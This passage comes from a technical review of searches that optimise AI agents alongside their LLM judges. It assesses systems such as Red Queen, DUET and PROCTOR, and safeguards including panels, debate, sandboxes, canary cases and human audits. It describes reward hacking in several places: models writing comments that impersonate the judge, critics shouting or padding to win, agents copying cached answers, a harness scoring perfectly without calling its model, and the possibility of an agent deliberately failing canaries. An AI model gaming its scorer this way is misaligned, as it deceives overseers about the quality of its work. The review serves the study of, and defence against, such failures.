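2. During the epoch, it tests other scorers on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with trusted answers.
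3. At a checkpoint, the scorer with the best anchor result takes over. A tie leaves the old one in place.
4. If the scorer changes, the search erases every score that depended on the old one.

Here a scorer has to agree with the anchor, so giving the agents higher marks does not help it, unlike in the outer loop of Seong and colleagues. For paper reviewers, the anchor was 100 real papers, half of them accepted by conferences. For proof graders, it was 100 human-graded solutions to Olympiad problems.

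Each score is stored with a list of the scorers that affected it, so a change of reviewer erases only the scores that depended on the old reviewer. The search keeps the results of executable tests and the finished work. The new scorer grades an old design's saved work only if the search returns to that design. The gap between checkpoints doubles each time, which keeps total re-grading below twice the number of evaluations in the search.

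When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, outdated scores built up, and the search stopped replacing its reviewer and kept returning to the same designs. The ranking of designs also hardly moved when the reviewer changed. With erasure, each new reviewer produced a lasting change in the ranking.

### How much a replacement can lose

The search compares scorers by a cautious estimate of their accuracy. For a scorer with S right and F wrong verdicts on the anchor, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how plausible each accuracy is given those results. A scorer with 9 right verdicts out of 10 gets an estimate of about 0.64, while one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73. The second scorer ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy because a high score on only 10 verdicts could more easily be luck.

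The estimates can still be wrong. Let Q be a scorer's exact score on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within η of it. If the search picks the scorer with the highest estimate, then

$$Q(\text{new}) \ \ge\ Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

In the worst case, the new scorer's estimate is η too high and the old scorer's is η too low. If estimates can be off by 3 points, a replacement can lower the anchor score by at most 6 points. If the search tests every scorer on the whole anchor and compares the exact scores, η is zero and the anchor score can't fall.

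This guarantee covers only the cases in the anchor. If a reviewer is right on 80 of 100 papers, its estimated accuracy on similar papers is 80%, with a standard error of 4 points. Its accuracy could be much lower on papers of a different kind, such as those written by the agents in the search.

### Results on code, papers and proofs

The main baseline is the same kind of search, but it doesn't change scorers. Both searches ran once in each domain, and the table shows the best agent from each run.

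| Task | Red Queen search | Baseline search | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 82.1% | 75.0% | Tests on 28 held-out tasks |
| Short coding tasks (Polyglot) | 71.7% | 69.9% | Tests on 166 held-out tasks |
| Writing scientific papers | 40.5% accepted | 21.8% accepted | Four model reviewers, including one from each search |
| Writing Olympiad proofs | 4.33 out of 7 | 3.73 out of 7 | Three model graders, including one from each search |

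The coding results have the most reliable measure, but the differences are small. In the DeepSWE experiment, where the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, the scores of 82.1% and 75.0% correspond to 23 and 21 tasks solved. On Polyglot, the difference is three tasks. The Red Queen search used the benchmarks' tests as well as the evolving code reviewer to guide it, so neither result shows that a model can replace the tests.

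It's also doubtful that the reviewer's verdicts produced the gain on DeepSWE. The search changed its reviewer 11 times but found the winning coding agent after only three changes. Until the last change, the reviewers accepted nearly everything, including 82% to 100% of the patches that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The final reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it rejected 65% of the ones that passed.

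The reviewer may also have helped because attempts to improve it could improve the coding agent too. Of the accepted patches that changed code, 83% edited code that the two shared, or edited both of them. Chance is another plausible explanation, since each search was run once and the results differed by two tasks.

For scientific papers, the lead is much larger. Even without the search's own reviewer, the average acceptance rate is 43.7% for the Red Queen agent and 25.7% for the baseline. Finding the best agent took about five times as many tokens as finding the baseline agent, but an earlier agent, found with about as many tokens as the baseline, still reached 38.8% on the full panel.

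No person read the papers, though. The agents worked from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, so the acceptance rate mostly measures how convincing the write-ups were to the models. Some of the edits that produced the winning agent recovered papers that a formatting fault had hidden, and others set a longer target length. The four reviewers' acceptance rates for the winning agent's papers ranged from 5% to 86%.

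The proof result is weaker. The Red Queen agent outscored a static system that people had designed for Olympiad problems, 4.33 to 4.07, only when the grader from its own search was included. Without that grader, the agent scored 4.03 and the static system 4.08. The published averages imply that the agent's own grader gave it about 4.9. That grader awarded full credit to 60% of the agent's proofs, while the other two graders awarded it to 40% and 45%.

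This could mean that the agent had adapted to its grader, or that the grader correctly gave high scores to good proofs that the others scored too low. On a held-out set, the grader agreed with human grades more often than the other graders did. With only 20 problems and a standard error of about 0.4 points, the results can't distinguish between these explanations. The agent still scored higher than the baseline's 3.60 when its own grader was left out.

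Iacob and colleagues also ran a smaller proof experiment to test the effect of changing the scorer during the search. The full system's grader matched 67.3% of human grades, compared with 65.7% when the scorer guiding the search stayed fixed. The full system's proof writer scored 3.60 out of 7, compared with 3.05 with the fixed scorer. The uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily in both comparisons, so it is unclear whether changing the scorer helped.

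### A reviewer that favoured machine-written papers

Checking a reviewer against an anchor of human-written papers can fail to reveal its mistakes on machine-written ones. The baseline search produced the study's most accurate paper reviewer, which matched human decisions on 88% of held-out human-written papers. It accepted 45% of those papers, but 64% to 86% of the machine-written papers, depending on which agent had written them.

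The Red Queen search tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's objective. When it replaced a reviewer, it collected the machine-written papers that the old one had accepted. Half of the next reviewer's score came from accuracy on papers that people had accepted, a quarter from accuracy on papers that people had rejected, and a quarter from rejecting the collected machine-written papers. A reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything gets only half the possible score.

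The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the Red Queen agents. Its prompt included a new warning not to be swayed by fluent writing alone. The correction reduced accuracy on human papers to 80%, compared with 84% for an earlier reviewer from the same search and 88% for the baseline's reviewer.

Iacob and colleagues describe the corrected reviewer as equally strict with human and machine-written papers, but its acceptance rates match only for agents from its own search. It accepted only 10% of the papers by the baseline's agent. Equal rates are also the right target only if the machine-written papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody measured. The correction treated every collected paper as one that the old reviewer should have rejected.

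Iacob and colleagues recognise that the scorers can drift if the anchor is weak or biased. A good anchor keeps them accurate but also limits them to the judgements it contains. Going beyond those judgements requires another objective, such as the penalty for accepting machine-written papers, and someone has to decide whether that objective is right.

### DUET

DUET, from October 2026, uses no trusted answers when it revises the scorer. It improves two agents, a solver that does the task and a grader that returns a score and a critique. In each round, the solver attempts a batch of tasks and the grader assesses the results. A third agent, the updater, then rewrites the grader's prompt in odd rounds and the solver's in even rounds. Changing one at a time makes it easier to tell which edit caused a change in the scores. In the main experiments, all three agents used Claude Opus 4.8.

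The updater revises the grader by comparing the grader's report with the actual work and looking for a general weakness, such as trusting a citation without opening it. The updater has no reference answer to check its diagnosis against. But DUET doesn't reward the grader for giving high scores, so it lacks the incentive for leniency found in Seong and colleagues' outer loop. The main danger is that the solver, grader and updater are the same model and could all make the same mistake.

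DUET also limits the size of each revision. The first update can write a whole prompt from scratch, but later updates have a limit that starts at four separate edits and shrinks to two. If a revision goes well over the limit, the updater gets one chance to shorten it, and DUET rejects the result if it still has more than twice the allowed number of edits. In a test on financial research, removing the limit reduced the grader's agreement with the reference preferences from 75.0% to 67.2%, slightly below its starting point.

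DUET instructs its updater to judge past edits by comparing the solver's earlier and later results on the same tasks, because scores from different rounds come from different graders. This removes differences in task difficulty, but the grader may still have changed between the two attempts. DUET keeps the old scores rather than erasing them as the Red Queen system does.

DUET uses labels after each round, when it tests both agents on a separate validation set. It keeps the best version of each agent and stops if neither improves for ten rounds. The final test uses each benchmark's own evaluator, not the grader that DUET trained. The next table shows solver scores averaged over three runs. Each baseline entry is the better of the scores from GEPA and SkillOpt, which both kept the initial grader throughout.

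| Benchmark | Before optimisation | Better baseline | DUET | DUET with the benchmark's evaluator as a fixed grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 96.0 |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 80.3 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 86.1 |
| Office work (GDPval) | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

Among the methods without reference answers, DUET had the highest average on all four benchmarks. It also beat both baselines on each benchmark when they used the benchmark's own evaluator during optimisation. But DUET differs from the baselines in its optimiser as well as its grader. The last column shows results for DUET's optimiser with the benchmark's evaluator in place of the evolving grader. The evolving grader did better on two benchmarks, worse on one and the same on the fourth. That is a good result for a grader that started with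 an empty prompt, but it doesn't show that changing the grader is better than having a good one from the start.

Gao and colleagues tested the grader on pairs of outputs that had a reference preference. Many of the pairs were deliberately misleading. In the financial pairs, for example, the worse answer always had more citations. The grader's agreement with the reference preferences rose from 67.9% to 75.0% on financial research and from 68.4% to 78.5% on office work, but by less than a percentage point on customer service and spreadsheets.

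The solver's gains don't closely follow the grader's. On customer service, the solver improved by 9.1 points and the grader by 0.6. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the solver again improved on that benchmark, from 83.3% to 89.6%, while the grader fell from 74.1% to 73.6%. On spreadsheets, the same model's grader gained 10 points and its solver only 0.7. Much of the solver's improvement may therefore come from the updater reading the work closely, which it could also do with a fixed grader.

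It is also unclear how much the labelled validation set helps. On office work, Gao and colleagues ran DUET for a fixed 50 rounds without using the set to choose a version or decide when to stop. The solver scored 53.1, compared with 52.2 in the normal setup, and the grader's agreement was 74.0% instead of 78.5%. Both differences are within the variation between runs. But the validation set for this benchmark had only three tasks, so it couldn't have provided much guidance. Labels might help more with a larger set, or in a run where the grader started to get worse.

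### Other choices about what stays fixed

Three other systems differ in which parts they let the search change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite the program that proposes improvements but keeps the scoring procedure fixed. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Xing Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) revises evaluation metrics together with the agents' skills, using a trusted reference set to select the metrics. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises both the agent and its evaluator without any labels. The table compares them with the systems above.

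| System | What stays fixed | What changes | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer loop of Seong and colleagues | Tasks and their success criteria | Worker's harness, evaluator, scoring function and editing agent | No fixed check on the evaluator |
| Hyperagents | Scoring procedure and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which design to revise | Agent and the program that improves it | Tests, simulator results, and human decisions and grades |
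| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Anchor throughout, and the scorer within each epoch | Agents, scorers and the meta-agent | Labelled anchor, plus tests for code |
| *Who Grades the Grader?* | Reference set | Metrics and agent skills | Trusted reference set |
| DUET | Models, tools and the updater's instructions | Solver's and grader's prompts | Labelled validation set |
| Verify by Doing | Model, task requirements, and rules for accepting changes | Agent's and evaluator's harnesses | Files and application state, but no labels |

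Agents can still improve a lot when the scoring procedure stays fixed. In the Hyperagents experiments, accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0% to 71% on held-out papers, compared with 63% for an existing reviewer. The 0% is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. The system also learned more general ways to improve, such as keeping a record of what it had tried. When Zhang and colleagues moved its improvement program to Olympiad grading, it produced much better graders than the original program, which usually made no progress in 50 attempts. Because the scoring procedure didn't change, scores on the same tasks remained comparable.

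Like the Red Queen system, *Who Grades the Grader?* uses trusted cases as an anchor. Iacob and colleagues report that the paper found this anchor kept the evolving metric reliable. Their Red Queen system also erases old scores and has objectives aimed at machine-made work that the anchor doesn't contain.

Verify by Doing, from November 2026, goes furthest in removing labels. It improves the agent and the evaluator while they work on a single task, then resets both before the next one. The evaluator uses tools to inspect files and applications. To test a revised evaluator, the system has the old and new versions inspect the same attempts. A reviewer with fixed instructions then compares their reports in both orders, and the new evaluator replaces the old one only if the reviewer prefers it both times. The agent's harness changes only if the revised version produces a new attempt that is clearly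 better according to the evaluation.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this raised the share of office-automation tasks completed from 22.3% to 37.0%. Keeping the evaluator fixed gave 35.4%, and preventing it from making new inspections gave 34.3%. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern on banking and professional tasks, where letting the evaluator change added 2.4 and 1.3 percentage points. These gains are similar in size to the variation between runs. In a more direct test, the initial and final evaluators chose from the same six attempts per task, and the final evaluator's choices passed 4.6 percentage points more often.

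The Red Queen system completed 33.7% of the automation tasks in this study, but Lin and colleagues had replaced its labelled anchor with observations from the task, so the result doesn't show how the system would perform with its main safeguard. A different search that could see the benchmark's scores reached 42.6%, so labels still helped. However, that search also used the scores to choose its final answers, an advantage it wouldn't have in a real deployment.

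An evaluator that inspects the evidence can still misread it. In one finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and selected an attempt that failed. Lin and colleagues warn that the agent, the evaluator and the reviewer may all misinterpret evidence in the same way. In these experiments, all three ran on the same model, and the system had no trusted answers that could have exposed a shared mistake.

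## Safeguards and the evidence for them

A designer can guard against a faulty score by improving the scorer, limiting how the rest of the system can use its scores, or checking the winning design afterwards. Improving the scorer is the obvious first step.

### Calibrating the judge

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi tried to make a lenient judge of code quality agree with reference scores on a five-point scale. Each round consisted of running the judge on 54 code directories, looking at the mismatches and changing the prompt. The directory counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

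| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% (25) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in back-end code | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed event subscriptions | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

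Four rounds of rewriting the rubric achieved nothing. The sixth round changed only the output order, so that the judge gave its reasoning before its score. A model that gives its score first then writes a justification for that number, so the reasoning can't affect the score. Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore advice in a rubric but can't avoid a fixed output order.

The evidence for this is weak. The last round matched five more directories than the fifth round and only three more than the original prompt, and Wahi ran each version once. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match them had scored the other 39, so the new order may mostly have brought the judge closer to that model.

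Wahi also reports that a prompt tuned on 15 directories reached 80% agreement on them, but only 51.9% on the full set. If the full set included those 15 and the verdicts on them didn't change, the judge matched the labels on 12 of the 15 and on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting probably caused the drop, although the switch from human to model-made labels may have contributed. Either way, measuring a judge's accuracy on the cases used to tune it gives an inflated estimate.

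Asking for the rationale before the score takes almost no extra effort, and Inspect's default grading prompt already does it, so it is worth doing even though the evidence for it is weak. It won't help when the reasoning itself is wrong, as with the judge that praised discarded errors as defensive programming.

### Panels of judges

If different judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Suppose J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then

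$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of judges, J_eff, is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance as the panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured it for a panel of nine models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

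The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made their errors independently, at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

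In the earlier example of a search over 100 designs, a single judge with independent errors led to a winner with a true quality of 1.8. Nine independent judges would raise that to 2.4. Nine judges with Kohli's correlation would raise it only to 2.1, and adding more would leave it at 2.1. This is a rough guide, because Kohli measured right-or-wrong verdicts instead of graded scores.

Newer models are more accurate but share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed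 panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% for the original three models. The mixed panel did best on a second dataset, about safety.

Errors that all the judges share do more harm in a search, because the search favors designs that benefit from them. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the judges' scores alone can't reveal such errors. If every judge gives a memo ten points too many for its confident tone, the scores are identical to those for a memo that really is ten points better. Comparing the judges' scores is therefore useful for catching individual mistakes, but it can't rule out a shared one.

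Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show this happening when a model's weights are trained. They trained a small Qwen model on school maths, and the reward was the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed in longer training while the reward kept rising. Averaging the estimates of four different models gave a smoother reward but did not prevent the collapse. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge's prompt included the right answer for 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly when it included the answer for 1%.

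A small number of trusted answers might not be enough in a harness search, because the search keeps the design with the highest average score, and one trusted answer among 100 tasks can change that average by at most a point.

Panels can still be worth using when they are cheap. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), replacing a jury of four agents with any one of them lowered the success rate from 67.3% to between 65.0% and 66.4% on search tasks, and from 61.1% to between 59.0% and 60.5% on coding tasks.

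### Debate

In a debate, a second model argues against the work before the judge decides. Google DeepMind tested debate as a way to train a model's weights in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which a model supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used difficult competition-style maths problems with known answers, so that they could measure true accuracy without using it in training.

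In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution. The judge then voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it received, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. A third version used the answer key as the reward, to estimate how well the model could do with a perfect scorer.

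| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. That gain was small, at two points, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

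The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques in which the critic used bold text and capital letters to demand a verdict against the solution. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because it was rewarded only for opposing them.

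When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, a single critique was not enough to keep its verdicts reliable. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with one critique.

This study gives little reason to expect that adding a critic to the judge would help in a harness search. In preliminary runs, critics not trained along with the solver did no better than no critic. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, another common design, led to faster reward hacking than scoring one at a time. Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak. A contract memo also has no final answer to check, so a persuasive but wrong critique would be harder to dismiss.

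Wahi proposes a related design in which one model lists the facts, two argue for and against the work, and a fourth decides. A confirmed serious defect would automatically cap the score. Wahi has not yet tested the design.

### Separating roles and overruling the judge

Wahi's other safeguards accept that the judge will make mistakes and limit its authority. In Wahi's system, called PROCTOR, no component can both propose a change and apply it:

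- A critic diagnoses why cases failed but can't write prompt text.
- An optimiser drafts a small change, called a patch, but can't run or apply it.
- A "Teacher" reads the patch and approves or rejects it.
- A coordinator runs the tests and applies approved patches. It is the only component with tools.

Before the Teacher sees a patch, simple mechanical checks reject it if it adds more than one example, makes more than two edits to the instructions, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. If S is the current prompt and p the patch, the system applies p only if

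$$M(p)=1\quad\text{and}\quad T(p)=1$$

and keeps it only if

$$R(S\oplus p)\ \ge\ R(S)$$

M is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the Teacher approves, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The Teacher can't overrule a failed mechanical check.

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty iterations:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
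| Patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Patch added too many examples | 2 |
| Patch replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed a case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

The six reversals are the most informative because the Teacher had approved all six patches, including one that lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a patch is therefore a poor substitute for running it. Both patches with too many examples seem to have resulted from inconsistent limits, since the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed one. The placeholder probably shouldn't count as a success, because a person caught it only after the search had promoted that prompt.

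Wahi did not run the same searches without these safeguards, so the count doesn't show how much they improved the final agents. The last condition is also weaker than it looks because, although comparing two pass rates is mechanical, a model judge decides at least part of what passes on many of the suites. The keyword-stuffed prompt described earlier would easily have met this condition, which also has no margin for noise.

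A cap on edits limits changes to the text but not to the agent's behavior. Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that one added line can change behavior a lot, while a long addition may barely change it. The optimiser also gets up to three attempts and keeps the Teacher's objections between them, so a patch accepted on the third attempt may be better only at satisfying the Teacher.

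Mechanical checks can be wrong too. The compliance suites accepted a quotation only if the words it shared with the human reviewer's passage made up at least half of the words found in either one. If the reviewer marked 40 words and the agent quoted only the 15 of them that mattered, the overlap was 15/40, or 0.375, and the check rejected a good quotation.

### Keeping answers and scoring code out of reach

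Mechanical safeguards are most convincing when they make the unwanted behavior impossible. For example, removing the cached answers and the agents' file tools ended the false perfect scores in Wahi's suites. Asking agents not to look at the answers would have been a weaker safeguard. Wahi later had to tell agents not to call the missing tools, and two of the four affected cases kept timing out until Wahi moved that instruction to the top of its section and stated that it took priority.

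*Truthgate* (2026) describes a version for agents that need to run code. Inside its sandbox, the agent can do anything, including editing the visible tests. A separate host re-runs the tests, compares the files and keeps a signed log of every tool call. The agent can't reach the host, so it can't alter this record.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives similar advice to users of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that evolves computer programs:

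- Put the scoring code in a file the model can't see.
- Reject programs that use functions for accessing the system or inspecting other code.
- Check that nothing outside the editable section has changed.
- Run the program twice on the same input and require identical output.
- Be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, since it has probably hard-coded the answer.

The guidance also warns that a search may raise one part of a combined score and neglect the rest. It suggests lowering the weight of that part, which may take two or three trial runs to get right. Google Cloud gives no figures for how often any of this works.

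Most of the advice would suit a harness search, except the repeat test, because an honest agent can give different outputs on two runs. A version of the timing test could be useful, since it would have flagged the household-task harness that reached a perfect score without calling its model.

Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, which make comparisons fairer because every candidate faces the same conditions. But fixed conditions are easier to exploit, so Ursekar and colleagues want future versions of HarnessOpt-Bench to vary the cases, the tools and the checking program from run to run. A search could do both by keeping conditions the same for all candidates within a round and changing them between rounds.

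### Held-out sets and their size

HarnessOpt-Bench protects its held-out tasks with an evaluation server that is separate from the optimiser's sandbox. The sandbox contains neither the credentials for the model services nor the code that enforces the budget, so the optimiser would have to escape it to break the rules. The system saves every candidate for later inspection. Most submitted harnesses had a test score below the best validation score from the same search. Ursekar and colleagues can't tell how much of this drop comes from selection and how much from harder test tasks, but a developer who reported the validation score would usually have overstated the result.

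They call the benchmark "hack-resistant, not hackproof", and a held-out set still can't expose a bias in a scorer it shares with the search.

The test sets in HarnessOpt-Bench have 36 to 99 tasks. Wahi's held-out sets usually had four to eight cases, so one case was worth 12.5 to 25 points. Suppose a patch breaks 10% of the cases an agent used to pass and fixes none. If the agent had passed every held-out case before, the chance that none of them reveals the damage is

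$$(1-0.1)^n$$

which is 66% for four cases and 43% for eight. It takes 29 cases to bring this below 5%. A perfect score on eight cases is also weak evidence, since an agent with a true pass rate of 69% would get one about 5% of the time.

Small held-out sets can't reliably confirm improvements either. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, a gain on eight cases is significant only if at least six go from fail to pass and none goes from pass to fail. With four cases, even four changes from fail to pass aren't enough. Wahi treats results from these sets as warnings of possible problems and uses no held-out set for suites with fewer than 20 cases, which make up seven of the ten suites.

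Wahi has more confidence in the largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The similar held-out gain is encouraging, but it amounts to two cases, only one more than the usual variation between runs.

### Cases that nobody should pass

A test case that no agent can pass honestly can reveal cheating. The faulty full-stop case in Wahi's contract suite did this by accident, when the agents that copied cached answers passed it. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and calls them canaries. A perfect score triggers an investigation instead of a promotion. Canaries can catch methods of cheating that the designer never thought of.

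*ImpossibleBench* automatically builds impossible coding tasks by changing one expected value in the tests or by adding a test that contradicts another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that these changes had broken the test files in 54 of the 348 tasks with a changed value and 66 of the 348 with a contradictory test, for example by leaving files that failed to compile. An agent that cheats may also fail when the test file is broken, which would make the agent look honest, so the impossible tasks need checking too.

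Canaries miss a lot. Gabor and colleagues note that *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful cheating, so it may overlook an agent that tries to cheat and still fails a test. An agent could also recognise a canary and fail it deliberately, though Wahi hasn't seen this happen. A canary won't detect a judge that favours certain phrases, because those phrases don't supply the impossible answer. Designers should also keep the canary out of the failures that the optimiser reads, because the optimiser might otherwise try to fix the failure by adding a rule about full stops.

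### Human audits of a random sample

People can't grade every candidate, but they can grade a sample of the work and use it to correct the judge. In its simplest form, the corrected score is

$$\text{judge's average on all the work}+\text{average of (human}-\text{judge) on the sample}$$

Suppose a judge gives the contract reviewer's new harness 80 points and the old one 74. A lawyer grades 15 random memos from each without knowing which harness wrote them. The lawyer's grades average 12 points below the judge's for the new harness and 3 below for the old one. The corrected scores are 68 and 71, which puts the old harness ahead by three points.

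The precision of this comparison depends on how much the gap between the lawyer's and the judge's scores varies from memo to memo. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the audit casts serious doubt on the six-point lead but doesn't settle which harness is better. Reducing the margin of error to one point, the smallest improvement Hugging Face's search accepted, would take nearly 800 memos from each harness. An audit of practical size can therefore detect a large bias in the judge but is too imprecise to guide each step of a search.

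*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses the same sample size in a constructed example, where a judge that favors long answers underrates a prompt for plainer writing. The correction works without anyone identifying the judge's bias, but it requires good human labels and a random sample. If people review only suspicious work, they will miss errors in work that looks fine.

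*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method in simulations where humans labeled 5% to 15% of the items. The method's conclusions stayed statistically valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items, because validity depends on the random audits and not on the judges' accuracy. A more accurate judge only reduces the number of human labels needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) adds that people should review more of the kinds of work where the model's ratings predict human ratings poorly.

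An audit of one agent's work may not apply to another's. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, people checked 225 answers that the judge had passed and 225 that it had failed, without seeing its verdicts. They found 22 wrong answers among the passes and 9 right ones among the failures. If those rates applied to an agent with a judged pass rate of 90%, its true rate would be about 82%. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the work being judged, so rates measured on one agent can't in general be assumed to hold for another. This is another reason to include the winner's own work in the audit.

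### Costs and the failures that remain

In one optimisation pass Wahi recorded on the 100-case suite, the critic, optimiser and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens in total, and running the suite used about 45 million. The mechanical checks used almost no compute. It therefore makes sense to run the mechanical checks first, the Teacher second and the full suite last. None of the safeguards before the full run rejected anything in that pass.

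Other safeguards take more computation or human time. A panel of nine judges needs nine times as many grading calls as a single judge, and a larger held-out set needs more runs of the agent. If a lawyer takes 20 minutes per memo, auditing 30 memos takes ten hours, which is practical once at the end of a search but not for every candidate.

Some failures can't be fixed mechanically. Wahi lists misjudged severity as an open problem, as in the case of the stray semicolon. Another is correct reasoning that the judge marks wrong because it differs from the reference explanation. A program can't resolve either problem without understanding the contract.

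Some overfitted instructions can't be detected from their wording alone. A rule that limits contracts to 12 months is sound if it comes from the client's policy, but it may reflect a coincidence in the test set if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases. The wording is the same either way, so someone has to find out where the rule came from.

| Failure | Safeguard | Strength of evidence |
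|---|---|---|
| Judge picks a score, then justifies it | Rationale before the score | Weak: one series of single runs on 54 directories |
| Mistakes of an individual judge | Panel of different models | Moderate, for small gains |
| Mistakes that all the judges share | Human audit of a random sample, including the winner's work | Strong in theory and simulation, but these studies did not test it in a harness search |
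| Model learns to fool its judge | Debate with a trained critic | Moderate for maths in weight training, none for harness searches |
| Patch reads well but works badly | Run it before keeping it | Moderate: six reversals, but no comparison without the check |
| Agent copies stored answers | Remove access, and plant unpassable cases | Strong for removing access; one accidental success for unpassable cases |
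| Design fits only the search tasks | Held-out set on a separate server | Strong for large sets, very weak for four to eight cases |
| Broken output earns a default score | Format checks before scoring | Weak: individual incidents |
| Misjudged severity | No mechanical remedy; human review | Not measured |
| Correct reasoning marked wrong | No mechanical remedy; human review | Not measured |
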